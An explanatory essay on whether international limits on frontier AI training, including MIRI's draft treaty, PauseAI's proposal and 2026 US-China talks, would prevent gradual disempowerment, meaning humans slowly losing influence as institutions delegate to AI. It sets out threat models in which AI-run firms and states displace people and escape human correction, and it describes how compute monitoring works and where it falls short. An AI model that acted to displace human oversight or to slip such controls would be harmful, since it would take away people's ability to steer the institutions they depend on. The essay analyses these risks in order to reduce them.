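# Whether international limits on frontier AI would stop gradual disempowerment

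## What gradual disempowerment is and why a treaty might not reach it

Gradual disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence over the economy, states and culture that results from many separate decisions to replace people with AI. It can happen without any AI system seizing power. A company gives its customer service to software because the software is cheaper, a ministry has similar software draft its regulations, and people ask it for advice they once asked of friends. Each of these is delegation, the handing over of a task or decision to AI. After enough delegation, people hold few positions from which they could change course. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) named the process.

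Most international agreements that researchers have proposed for advanced AI would stop or slow the development of models stronger than today's best (a "frontier limit") and leave people free to use existing models. These agreements are not aimed at gradual disempowerment. Would they stop it anyway if the major powers signed and complied?

There is a simple argument that a treaty would stop gradual disempowerment. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the case for existential risk from AI to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. One way they list for humanity to survive is a ban on AI research, which would make the first premise false. On that reasoning, one agreement would block every route to catastrophe, whether through a rogue system or a slow loss of human influence, because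 every route requires powerful AI.

Gradual disempowerment may be the exception, because it doesn't require a forbidden training run. A firm that replaces its accountants with a model already on sale breaks no rule about building new models. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers it far harder to coordinate against the use of AI than against its development, and he asks how anyone who thinks the easier task impossible could expect to succeed at the harder one. However, the published scenarios assume that AI keeps improving without interruption, and a frontier limit would interrupt it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises that assumption. Whether a treaty would stop gradual disempowerment depends largely on how much of the argument holds without it.

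### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well a system satisfies what people want. AI researchers normally apply the word to AI models, but here it also covers economies and governments. Their argument has six steps.

1. People take part in large societal systems, and these broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep the systems on that course: deliberate human action, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' own reliance on human labour and thought.
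3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both of these weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can aggravate trouble in the rest. Economic power buys influence over policy, for example, and policy can then generate more economic power.
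6. If several systems drift together, people probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme case unable to keep themselves alive.

Their example for the economy is a cup of coffee. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas have all done their part, mostly out of self-interest. They don't need to care about the drinker as long as the drinker can pay, and the drinker has money mainly because he or she can do work that somebody will pay for. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. People are therefore the main source of demand and a large part of supply. If AI does the work instead, households lose wages, and their spending shrinks too unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented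 scale.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that this picture is simplified and omits monopolies and much else. The two percentages also measure how large the human role is now, in an economy that has always needed workers, so we can only infer how an economy that no longer needs them would behave.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Explicit alignment is what people do on purpose to steer a system, such as voting, boycotting a company, going on strike or donating. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they cannot run without human work, taxes and cooperation. A government that needs skilled taxpayers and willing soldiers has reason to educate them and to avoid provoking them too far, whoever is in office, and even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police. Explicit alignment often depends on implicit alignment. A strike, for example,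 works only because the employer needs the strikers, so it loses its force once the employer can run the plant without them. This is why, according to the third claim, both kinds weaken together.

The evidence for implicit alignment is indirect. Kulveit and colleagues say its importance is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a world without it. That is fair, but it also means nobody has tested the claim directly. The nearest thing to a test is the rentier state, whose government lives on oil or similar revenue, so it depends less on taxing its citizens and tends to be less accountable to them. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit compares future countries run mostly by AI to today's oil states. But oil states still need the loyalty of their elites and armies, so they don't show what would happen if rulers no longer depended on people at all.

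Mowshowitz accepts the general claim but doubts that tax is what matters. He puts more weight on people's ability to withhold their work or rebel. Suppose a limit stopped AI at a level where it could do most office work but very little policing. Governments would then depend less on income tax from office workers, while police could still refuse to keep order. Someone who thinks taxation keeps governments accountable would worry about that world much more than someone who thinks the possibility of revolt does.

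As Mowshowitz points out, the six claims don't depend on AI systems being misaligned, disobeying instructions, revolting or colluding. Some critics find this reassuring. They argue that if every AI faithfully served some person, that person could ask it where things were heading and act on the answer. The likely result would then be a dangerous concentration of power among the owners of AI, but some people would still be in charge. Mowshowitz replies that many systems will not be under anyone's day-to-day control, because owners who let AI act on its own will beat owners who insist on approving everything. The strength of this reply depends on how much competitive pressure firms and governments face, which therefore matters to the whole argument.

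### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The sixth claim covers two different futures. In the first, relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose influence. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, and people live on investments, government transfers or a basic income. Meanwhile, AI systems make more and more of the decisions about what the economy produces. High growth figures make the change hard to see. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider reach than ever but whose cultures are marginal within the states around them.

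In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs. AI-run businesses outbid households for land and energy, or the supply chains that feed people decay because other customers pay more. Some things, such as entertainment, might still be cheap.

Many people would accept relative disempowerment in exchange for great wealth. Kulveit and colleagues count it as an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living falls, because humanity would no longer direct resources toward goals it chose. People's comfort could also be insecure, since it would depend on institutions that no longer need them. If the state pays everyone's income, it gains the leverage over citizens that they used to have over it.

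*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as an endpoint distinct from extinction and the collapse of civilisation. It describes three steps towards that endpoint: AI takes over consequential authority, people become less able to act on their own behalf, and then the realistic means of restoring that ability disappear. People can delegate a great deal to AI without reaching the endpoint if they keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. An international agreement could in principle act on any of the steps, including the last.

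The structural loss also differs from what may happen to one person in one conversation, which *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world chatbot use, calls "situational" disempowerment. The study describes the gradual kind as more permanent and pervasive. It also says that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. Displacement could therefore begin with AI that still needs a person working with it.

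### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea of gradual disempowerment is older than the term. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described a catastrophe without a dramatic event, in which machine learning widens the gap between goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and goals that are hard to measure, such as less crime. Companies, police forces and legislatures get better at pursuing the measurable goals until human reasoning no longer steers the result. Christiano expected that there might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, and that any state that slowed down would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) imagined a "production web". Managers adopt software that turns out to do their own jobs, and firms that keep human staff lose to firms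 that don't. Eventually, automated companies in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing supply one another with everything they need and have no commercial reason to protect people. Along the way, people fail to agree on when and how much to slow down. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguished "decisive" risk, a sudden catastrophe caused by a very advanced AI, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, allow for an economy that appears to thrive throughout.

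Kasirzadeh also argues that the two kinds of risk need different governance. Decisive risk calls for centralised control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development. Accumulative risk calls for many separate bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for trouble spreading between banks. Kasirzadeh wants both kinds of governance. A frontier limit is the centralised kind, and it appeals partly because inspectors would know what to look for. Gradual disempowerment would be harder for them to detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control may go unnoticed until people have already given their authority away.

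### Training a model and using it

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjust those numbers little by little to improve the model's output. Inference is running the model after training, for instance to answer a question or check an invoice. Both take computing power, or compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Totals for large models are written as powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP means a one followed by 24 zeros. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the total used in training is a key determinant of what a model can do. This is why so many proposals rely on a training threshold, a number of FLOP above which nobody may train a model, or may do so only under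 monitoring.

The developer trains the model and the deployer uses it. The deployer is usually a customer of the developer, but one company may be both. CBS News gives the example of a hammer manufacturer whose rival buys robots and AI agents that make hammers faster and more cheaply than people can. The technology company that built the robots is the developer. The rival is a deployer, and the manufacturer must become one too or go out of business.

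The deployer decides whether to replace the workers, and does so through inference, whereas a training threshold binds the developer. The threshold affects the hammer factory only indirectly, through the capability ceiling, which is the highest level of AI ability available to anyone while the limit holds. If making hammers requires robots more capable than the ceiling allows, the staff keep their jobs for as long as the ceiling stays below that level. If such robots were on sale before the limit took effect, the agreement does not cover them.

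### What a limit might do to delegation

A frontier limit might stop delegation by leaving enough work beyond AI's reach that institutions still need people. It might slow delegation, so that the same replacements happen later and people have more time to prepare or object. Or it might leave delegation unchanged, because existing models can already do the tasks in question and the pace of adoption depends on something else, such as cost or habit. The effect could vary by type of work and institution. The same limit might stop delegation in surgery but not in telephone support, and it might affect an economy differently from a police force.

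The effect of a limit depends heavily on whether it stops frontier AI development or only slows it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes mild restrictions on the size of new training runs, which slow development, from intense ones, which stop it. If development stops, the cap stays fixed and the main uncertainty is how much the models under it can do. If development only slows, the cap keeps rising, and the outcome depends mainly on how people use the extra years.

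A limit on frontier AI may slow development without stopping it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that a cap on training compute will not pause AI development even if it is below the amounts developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms keep producing stronger models from the same compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, adds restrictions on research for this reason. Finke also expects signatories to raise a cap in stages as they meet agreed conditions. One condition he discusses is a scientific consensus that methods for aligning superintelligent AI work. That would be a sensible test for the danger of a rogue system but a poor one for gradual disempowerment, which can happen even if AI does as it is told. A treaty with only this condition could therefore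 raise its cap as planned while institutions still had strong reasons to replace people.

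## What the proposed limits forbid and what they leave permitted

No government has signed an international limit on frontier AI, so drafts are the best guide to what one might contain. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a research organisation that considers catastrophe the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. It published an informal guide to the text, the *Summary*, in May 2026.

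The draft has fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. Below the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and keep the definitions up to date. The drafters call their numbers best guesses that need further study. The draft forbids members to deploy only one kind of system, superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The other articles restrict steps that might lead to superintelligence.

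### Training

Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it in advance, open the training code and data to supervised review, and obtain written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The inspectors check that the run uses only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without reporting it.

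Another version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same thresholds but weaker control of the middle band. An international agency reviews each run, and the developer may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can give notice that it needs longer. Models for particular trades could well fall in this band. Under MIRI's later text, either superpower could block such a model by withholding its signature.

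The proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025. The drafters estimate that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by the middle of that year. They set it low to leave a margin for better algorithms. The ban applies only to making new models, so it would not remove the capabilities people already have, and everyone may keep running existing models. Developers have released many of these for anyone to download, and the drafters think it infeasible to stop people using them.

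The draft treats it as feasible to stop people from changing existing models very much. It classes any further training of an existing model as "post-training" and bans it above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP needs approval, and anything smaller is unrestricted. A company could therefore still take a model from 2025 and tune it on its own invoices. The post-training limit is probably the part of Article IV that matters most for delegation, because it restricts AI capabilities to what existing models can do plus what modest retraining can add.

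### Chips

The drafters propose to enforce these limits through hardware. They measure computing capacity in H100s, Nvidia chips that AI companies use in large numbers. Any linked group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the government has declared to the technical body. Governments would have 120 days to move the chips into these facilities.

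The figure of 16 follows from the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at the usual sixteen-bit precision. The drafters assume that a cheat would use eight-bit precision, which roughly doubles the speed, but would keep the chips busy only half the time, so the average speed stays about the same. At that rate, an unmonitored cluster of this size would reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in two years.

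Owners keep their chips, and large datacentres can stay where they are. Under Article VII, inspectors confirm what the chips are doing. They may use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and the operator's declarations, some of which they check by rerunning the work. They can also use the fact that, with 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. A cluster with slow cables can serve customers well but is nearly useless for a large training run. If the inspectors cannot be confident about a facility, its chips must be switched off.

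Inspectors therefore hope to find clusters running inference. The drafters' notes give running existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use. Once inspectors are satisfied that a cluster is doing inference and not prohibited research, it does not matter to them whether the model is translating menus or deciding a ministry's benefit claims. Nobody has to report what work the model has taken over or from whom. The monitoring does not cover a firm that runs an openly released model on 16 chips or fewer.

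The draft could still affect delegation by changing the price of computing. Article VI lets the Executive Council cap yearly production of AI chips, with room for replacements and a modest expansion, and Article VIII restricts the design of more efficient chips. If demand for AI work kept growing while the stock of chips stayed nearly fixed, running models would become more expensive and some employees would remain cheaper than software for longer. In the short run, though, existing models might well become cheaper to run, because chips that developers now use for large training runs would become available for inference. The production cap is also optional, and is meant to prevent a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement.

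### Research and the exceptions

The drafters restrict research because better algorithms would weaken a limit on FLOP alone, a problem Finke also sees in compute caps. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and the ban would no longer cover it. Some advances bring faster reductions, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which cut the requirement by a factor of about seven on its own.

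Article VIII would restrict work on better methods for training general-purpose systems, ways of spreading training across scattered machines, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters think this is practicable because they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers.

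The exceptions are generous. Research on specific applications stays free, including the article's examples of medical diagnosis and industrial automation, and the article encourages robotics for specific tasks. Article IV also lets the technical body authorise training runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These exceptions make sense if the worry is a machine that could destroy humanity, since a self-driving lorry could not. But much of what they protect is the replacement of people, which drives gradual disempowerment.

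The draft is less clear about methods that get more out of a finished model without retraining it, such as better prompts and scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and steers it through a long task. Article II excludes prompting from the "methods used to create frontier models", and the restriction in Article VIII refers to methods of training. Yet the drafters write in their notes that the ban would also need to cover advances in inference algorithms, and they concede that a new way of prompting could make an old AI perform much better. Whether an existing model can take over a job often depends on this kind of improvement, so the technical body's interpretation of Article VIII would matter a great deal.

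### Why the drafters spared inference

MIRI's drafters wanted to "preserve economically valuable inference on existing AI models" while avoiding the risks of further advances, and they describe the result as a compromise between political viability and effectiveness.

Permission to use AI is the main incentive for countries to join the agreement. Members may keep their chips if they accept supervision, while countries that stay out can't buy more. The drafters also mention cutting off outsiders' online access to AI models as a possible further measure. A treaty that also rationed members' use of AI would give countries much less reason to join, and it would deprive members of benefits from current systems that the drafters want to keep.

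The other reason is that the drafters think it is much easier to check whether somebody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous. They write that controls on inference would require more invasive measures. AI companies already screen conversations for signs that a user is trying to make a biological weapon, for example, but the drafters do not know how thorough this screening is. The scheme also relies on there being few chip factories, few large datacentres and a few thousand key researchers, whereas almost every firm and public office in the world could deploy AI.

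These reasons depend partly on what models could do in 2025. The drafters accept that controls must extend to inference if somebody trains an AI that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, or one that could substantially automate AI development. In August 2025 they saw no obvious sign that existing models could do either. The longer governments wait, the weaker this part of the case becomes. But even if controls covered inference, inspectors would be looking for weapons work and AI research, so they would still allow an AI that had replaced a firm's accounts department.

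The draft touches on gradual disempowerment only in its explanatory text. There, the drafters argue that a halt would be an effective tool against mass unemployment caused by AI, and they suggest that world leaders might refuse to lift it until they had solved or reduced problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. That is a better test than the one in Finke's account, where agreement that alignment methods work could be enough to raise the cap. But the articles themselves run for an unlimited time, set no conditions for ending the halt and leave amendments to the Executive Council. Even with this condition, if existing models put many people out of work during the halt, the treaty would keep the ban on new models in force while the models that caused the unemployment kept running.

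### Pauses and pledges

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes a treaty for all members of the United Nations. It would ban the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, a 2023 model, unless their safety can be guaranteed. A system counts as more powerful if its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP, if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), or if developers expect it to outperform GPT-4. The FLOP limit is ten times MIRI's, but PauseAI is stricter about release. An international agency would have to approve deployments, and a model could enter service only if testers found no dangerous capabilities in it. A model that is very good at clerical work but has no dangerous capabilities would pass these tests.

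PauseAI also wants the pause to last until people can keep such systems under democratic control, which is closer to the concerns of Kulveit and colleagues than a purely technical condition would be. For the longer term, it suggests limits on publishing "runtime improvements" because these could greatly change what existing models can do. This is the closest PauseAI comes to addressing inference.

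The proposals of 2026 are milder. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its central request, quoted in Fortune (2026), is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also reads the statement as a request to prepare for later coordination. He adds that it shows how many people in the laboratories expect automated AI research to speed up soon. MIRI's drafters named such a speed-up as one of two developments that would make controls on inference necessary.

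Automated AI development is itself a form of delegation, since AI does work that AI researchers used to do. A government that wanted to pace it might have to limit how laboratories use their existing models. But the employees were worried about losing control of a very fast process, and their request does not cover delegation in other industries.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation (ANI, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*). Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google,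 signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Both arrangements let outsiders observe the developer. On a generous reading, that brings its training, research and releases under some scrutiny. But the evaluators and auditors would have no say over the developer's customers, who decide whether to replace their staff.

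### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have started differently, by agreeing in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue about "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, with the next meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds the aim of keeping human judgment in control.

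The day after Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

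VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. Bessent did not define a major military action or what it takes to be "involved", so a general who approved everything the system proposed could still count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless the limits are clear, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

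Still, the agreement between Trump and Xi is the only one of these international efforts directly about delegation, since it requires a person to take part in a certain type of decision. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports Bessent's explanation of why rivals could agree on such a rule. He says that keeping a human in major military operations has nothing to do with competition, and he treats the race for better AI, in which the United States "must stay ahead", as a separate matter. Mowshowitz expects agreements on the use of AI to be much harder to reach than agreements on its development, but here the two governments accepted a rule on use and no limit on development.

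I wouldn't count that heavily against him, because the rule is easy to accept. Nobody has to verify it, and it applies to decisions that generals are probably in no hurry to give up. Restricting commercial use would be harder. Frudd reports that Trump is open to moderate regulation as long as it does not destroy "trillions of dollars of value", and Trump could think that limits on how companies use AI would do that.

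MIRI's suggested path to its treaty also begins with a rule on use. In the first stage, the two countries would jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of large training runs, and only after that negotiate limits on training. The dialogue resembles the early stages of this plan, but neither government has said it intends to follow the later ones.

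### Thresholds in existing law

Some governments already have rules that depend on training compute, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines three sets of them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP. The United Kingdom's emerging code of practice uses comparable benchmarks but has no statutory force. Ansari found that none of the three sets of thresholds attaches any obligation to inference. Other parts of the AI Act do govern particular uses and require human oversight of some of them.

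Compared activity by activity, the instruments leave the right-hand side of the table almost empty. "Monitored" includes duties to report and voluntary audits.

| Instrument | Training | Research | Release | Inference | Use by deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Restricted | Restricted | Untouched, except for superintelligence | Monitored, to rule out training and banned research | Untouched |
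| PauseAI's proposal | Restricted | Untouched; limits on publication suggested for later | Restricted | Untouched | Untouched |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Untouched; asks for tools to pace it | Untouched; asks for tools to pace it | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Monitored; slower pace proposed | Monitored | Monitored | Untouched | Untouched |
| White House Accord | Monitored | Monitored | Monitored | Untouched | Untouched |
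| US-China dialogue | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched; testing methods to be shared | Untouched | Restricted in major military actions |
| EU AI Act threshold | Monitored | Untouched | Monitored | Untouched | Untouched |
| US executive order (revoked) | Monitored | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

Governments can interrupt the use of a model after its release if they are alarmed enough. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and divided it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. In both cases, the danger of particular capabilities prompted the authorities to act.

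Ansari's own objection to the thresholds also concerns capability. A model can do better if it works longer on a problem, or if it makes many attempts and keeps the best one. As an illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation when answering. If this is right, the objection applies to MIRI's draft too, because the capability ceiling could rise even during a complete halt in training as deployers used more computation on each answer. The drafters admit that their plan relies on training remaining the main source of progress, and they mention "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as an early sign that this may be changing.

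Ansari then asks what rules on inference could look like in practice, and rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring AI use, verifying it or enforcing limits on it. Fifteen build on technology that a major provider already runs commercially. That rating means that the underlying technology exists, not that a regulator could depend on it. It assumes a cooperative deployer and users of low or moderate skill. Someone who retrains a model can strip out the controls inside it, though controls on the provider's platform may survive. The ratings leave out models that people run on their own hardware. They are also mostly one person's judgment. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

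No mechanism was rated adequate against a highly capable state that deploys AI itself. This may not matter much to a domestic regulator, because most companies obey the law most of the time. But an international agreement on delegation would have to bind governments, which are among the deployers that Kulveit and colleagues worry about most. Even a complete record of what a ministry asked its AI system would not show which of those questions officials used to answer themselves.

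## How far existing AI could replace people if training stopped

The proposed limits barely restrict the use of existing models, so a halt in training could stop gradual disempowerment only by keeping AI too weak to take over enough of what people do. There is a good case that a halt would do this. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence mainly because machines become more competitive in "almost all societal functions", including paid work, decision-making, art and companionship. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to work the machines could not do. AI might do that work too. If a treaty held AI at a level where it could do arithmetic and drafting but failed at much else, employers would still need staff, governments would still need taxpayers and willing police officers, and strikes would still cause disruption.

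MIRI's drafters claim, without arguing it at length, that a halt would work against mass unemployment. The claim relies on the same idea, and it holds only if the ceiling is low enough to keep people employed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they list rapid automation among the dangers that humanity could probably survive. They associate permanent disempowerment with AI systems that stop behaving as tools, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think obedient tools could be enough to cause it.

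An August 2026 critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, provides some indirect support for the case for a halt. Jedlička objects that the gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress and that every feedback loop in them makes matters worse, whereas real societies also push back. People organise, parties take up their cause, and a change in how the public sees a technology can reverse a trend. He borrows an image from the history of weapons, in which an invention opens a door and people then decide whether to walk through it. A treaty would be a very strong form of pushback, and it would give the other forms time to develop.

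However, the objection concerns progress, and a halt would only prevent new capabilities. People could still delegate more tasks to today's models, so it matters how much those models can already do.

### Where the ceiling would sit

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that existing AI could not replace very many people. He guessed that if progress stopped at once, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. His main reason was that models lack continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it. A new employee has usually stopped making first-week mistakes by the sixth month, whereas a model starts each task much as it started the last. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz is less sceptical about many of Patel's points. But if Patel is right, the halt in MIRI's draft would be quite effective, because the draft also restricts research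 into new training methods, and continual learning may well need one.

Models have improved a great deal since then. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 214 minutes for GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, though a later correction lowered figures for recent models by up to a fifth. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about as far as METR's tasks can measure reliably. A treaty that stopped training in the summer of 2025 would have left much less capable models in use than one that did so the following spring.

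A model that succeeds half the time is still a poor replacement for an employee. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, focuses on this problem in his lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose steeply, but reliability, which includes giving the same result twice, coping with small changes and recognising one's own errors, rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a firm could hand those tasks over to it. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan says that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguishes between these cases.

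So benchmarks don't directly show what share of work AI could replace. The METR figures suggest that Patel's estimate is out of date, but Narayanan's suggest that it may be less out of date than the rise in task length implies.

### A simple model of a halt

Economists often describe production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. A simple version of this model can show what a halt might protect. In it, all tasks matter equally, AI can do a share b of them, and people must do the rest. A unit of any task costs r if AI does it and w, the wage, if a person does. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, s, measures how readily buyers switch from one task to another when relative prices change. If s is above 1, buyers switch so readily that a task's share of total spending rises when it becomes cheaper. If s is below 1, buyers need some of every task, so the cheaper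 task's share falls and spending shifts to the tasks that are still expensive.

Under these assumptions, firms that minimise their costs spend on each task in proportion to its unit cost raised to the power 1 − s. People's tasks absorb (1 − b) × w^(1−s) and AI's tasks absorb b × r^(1−s). Dividing both by w^(1−s) gives the human share of cost:

(1 − b) / [(1 − b) + b(r/w)^(1−s)]

Suppose AI costs a hundredth of the wage, so r/w = 0.01. If s = 0.5, then (r/w)^(1−s) is the square root of 0.01, or 0.1. When AI can do 80% of tasks, the human share is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 71%. People do a fifth of the tasks but receive most of the money because AI's work costs so little.

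| Human share of cost at r/w = 0.01 | b = 0.8 | b = 0.95 | b = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.3 | 86% | 57% | 20% |
| s = 0.5 | 71% | 34% | 9% |
| s = 1 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| s = 2 | 0.25% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

The date of the freeze matters because it roughly fixes b. At s = 0.5, people keep more than half of the spending until AI can do about 91% of tasks, after which their share drops quickly. Governments could therefore act quite late and still protect most wages. At s = 2, people would have lost half of the spending by the time AI could do 1% of tasks, so a halt at any plausible date would come too late. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), which uses a more detailed model of the same kind, also finds that labour's share falls steadily as the automated range grows and collapses only when that range covers everything.

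### Are tasks weak links?

The best argument for a low s comes from the economics of "weak links". A hospital with unlimited free diagnosis can still treat only as many patients as its nurses can look after. Likewise, if s is below 1 and an economy could do unlimited amounts of every task except one, its total output would equal its output of that one task. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model American growth on this principle and set s at 0.3.

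Jones and Tonetti have two reasons for the number. The first is that recent estimates of how easily capital substitutes for labour run from about 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as an upper limit on s because they include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. The second is the history of computing. Chips hold 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, and computers are widespread, yet computers' share of American business income only rose from around 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3.0%. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as the formula predicts for s below 1.

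In an essay on remote work published by the research organisation Epoch AI, an economist concludes instead that tasks people can do remotely and tasks they can't are probably easy to substitute for one another. On that assumption, automating all remote work would double the size of the economy in the most conservative scenario, and the economist thinks growth of more than tenfold is more likely. If the elasticity is that high, the bottom rows of the table apply. However, the two analyses measure slightly different things, since Jones and Tonetti look at individual tasks across the whole economy and the Epoch AI essay compares two large bundles of work. For example, a customer might accept an online consultation in place of a visit even if neither could go ahead without somebody answering the phone.

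The evidence for weak links is better because it comes from data on how firms and buyers have behaved, but all of it concerns machines that left most tasks to people. Nobody knows whether buyers would still insist on the human part of a service if the automated substitute were a hundred times cheaper and nearly as good.

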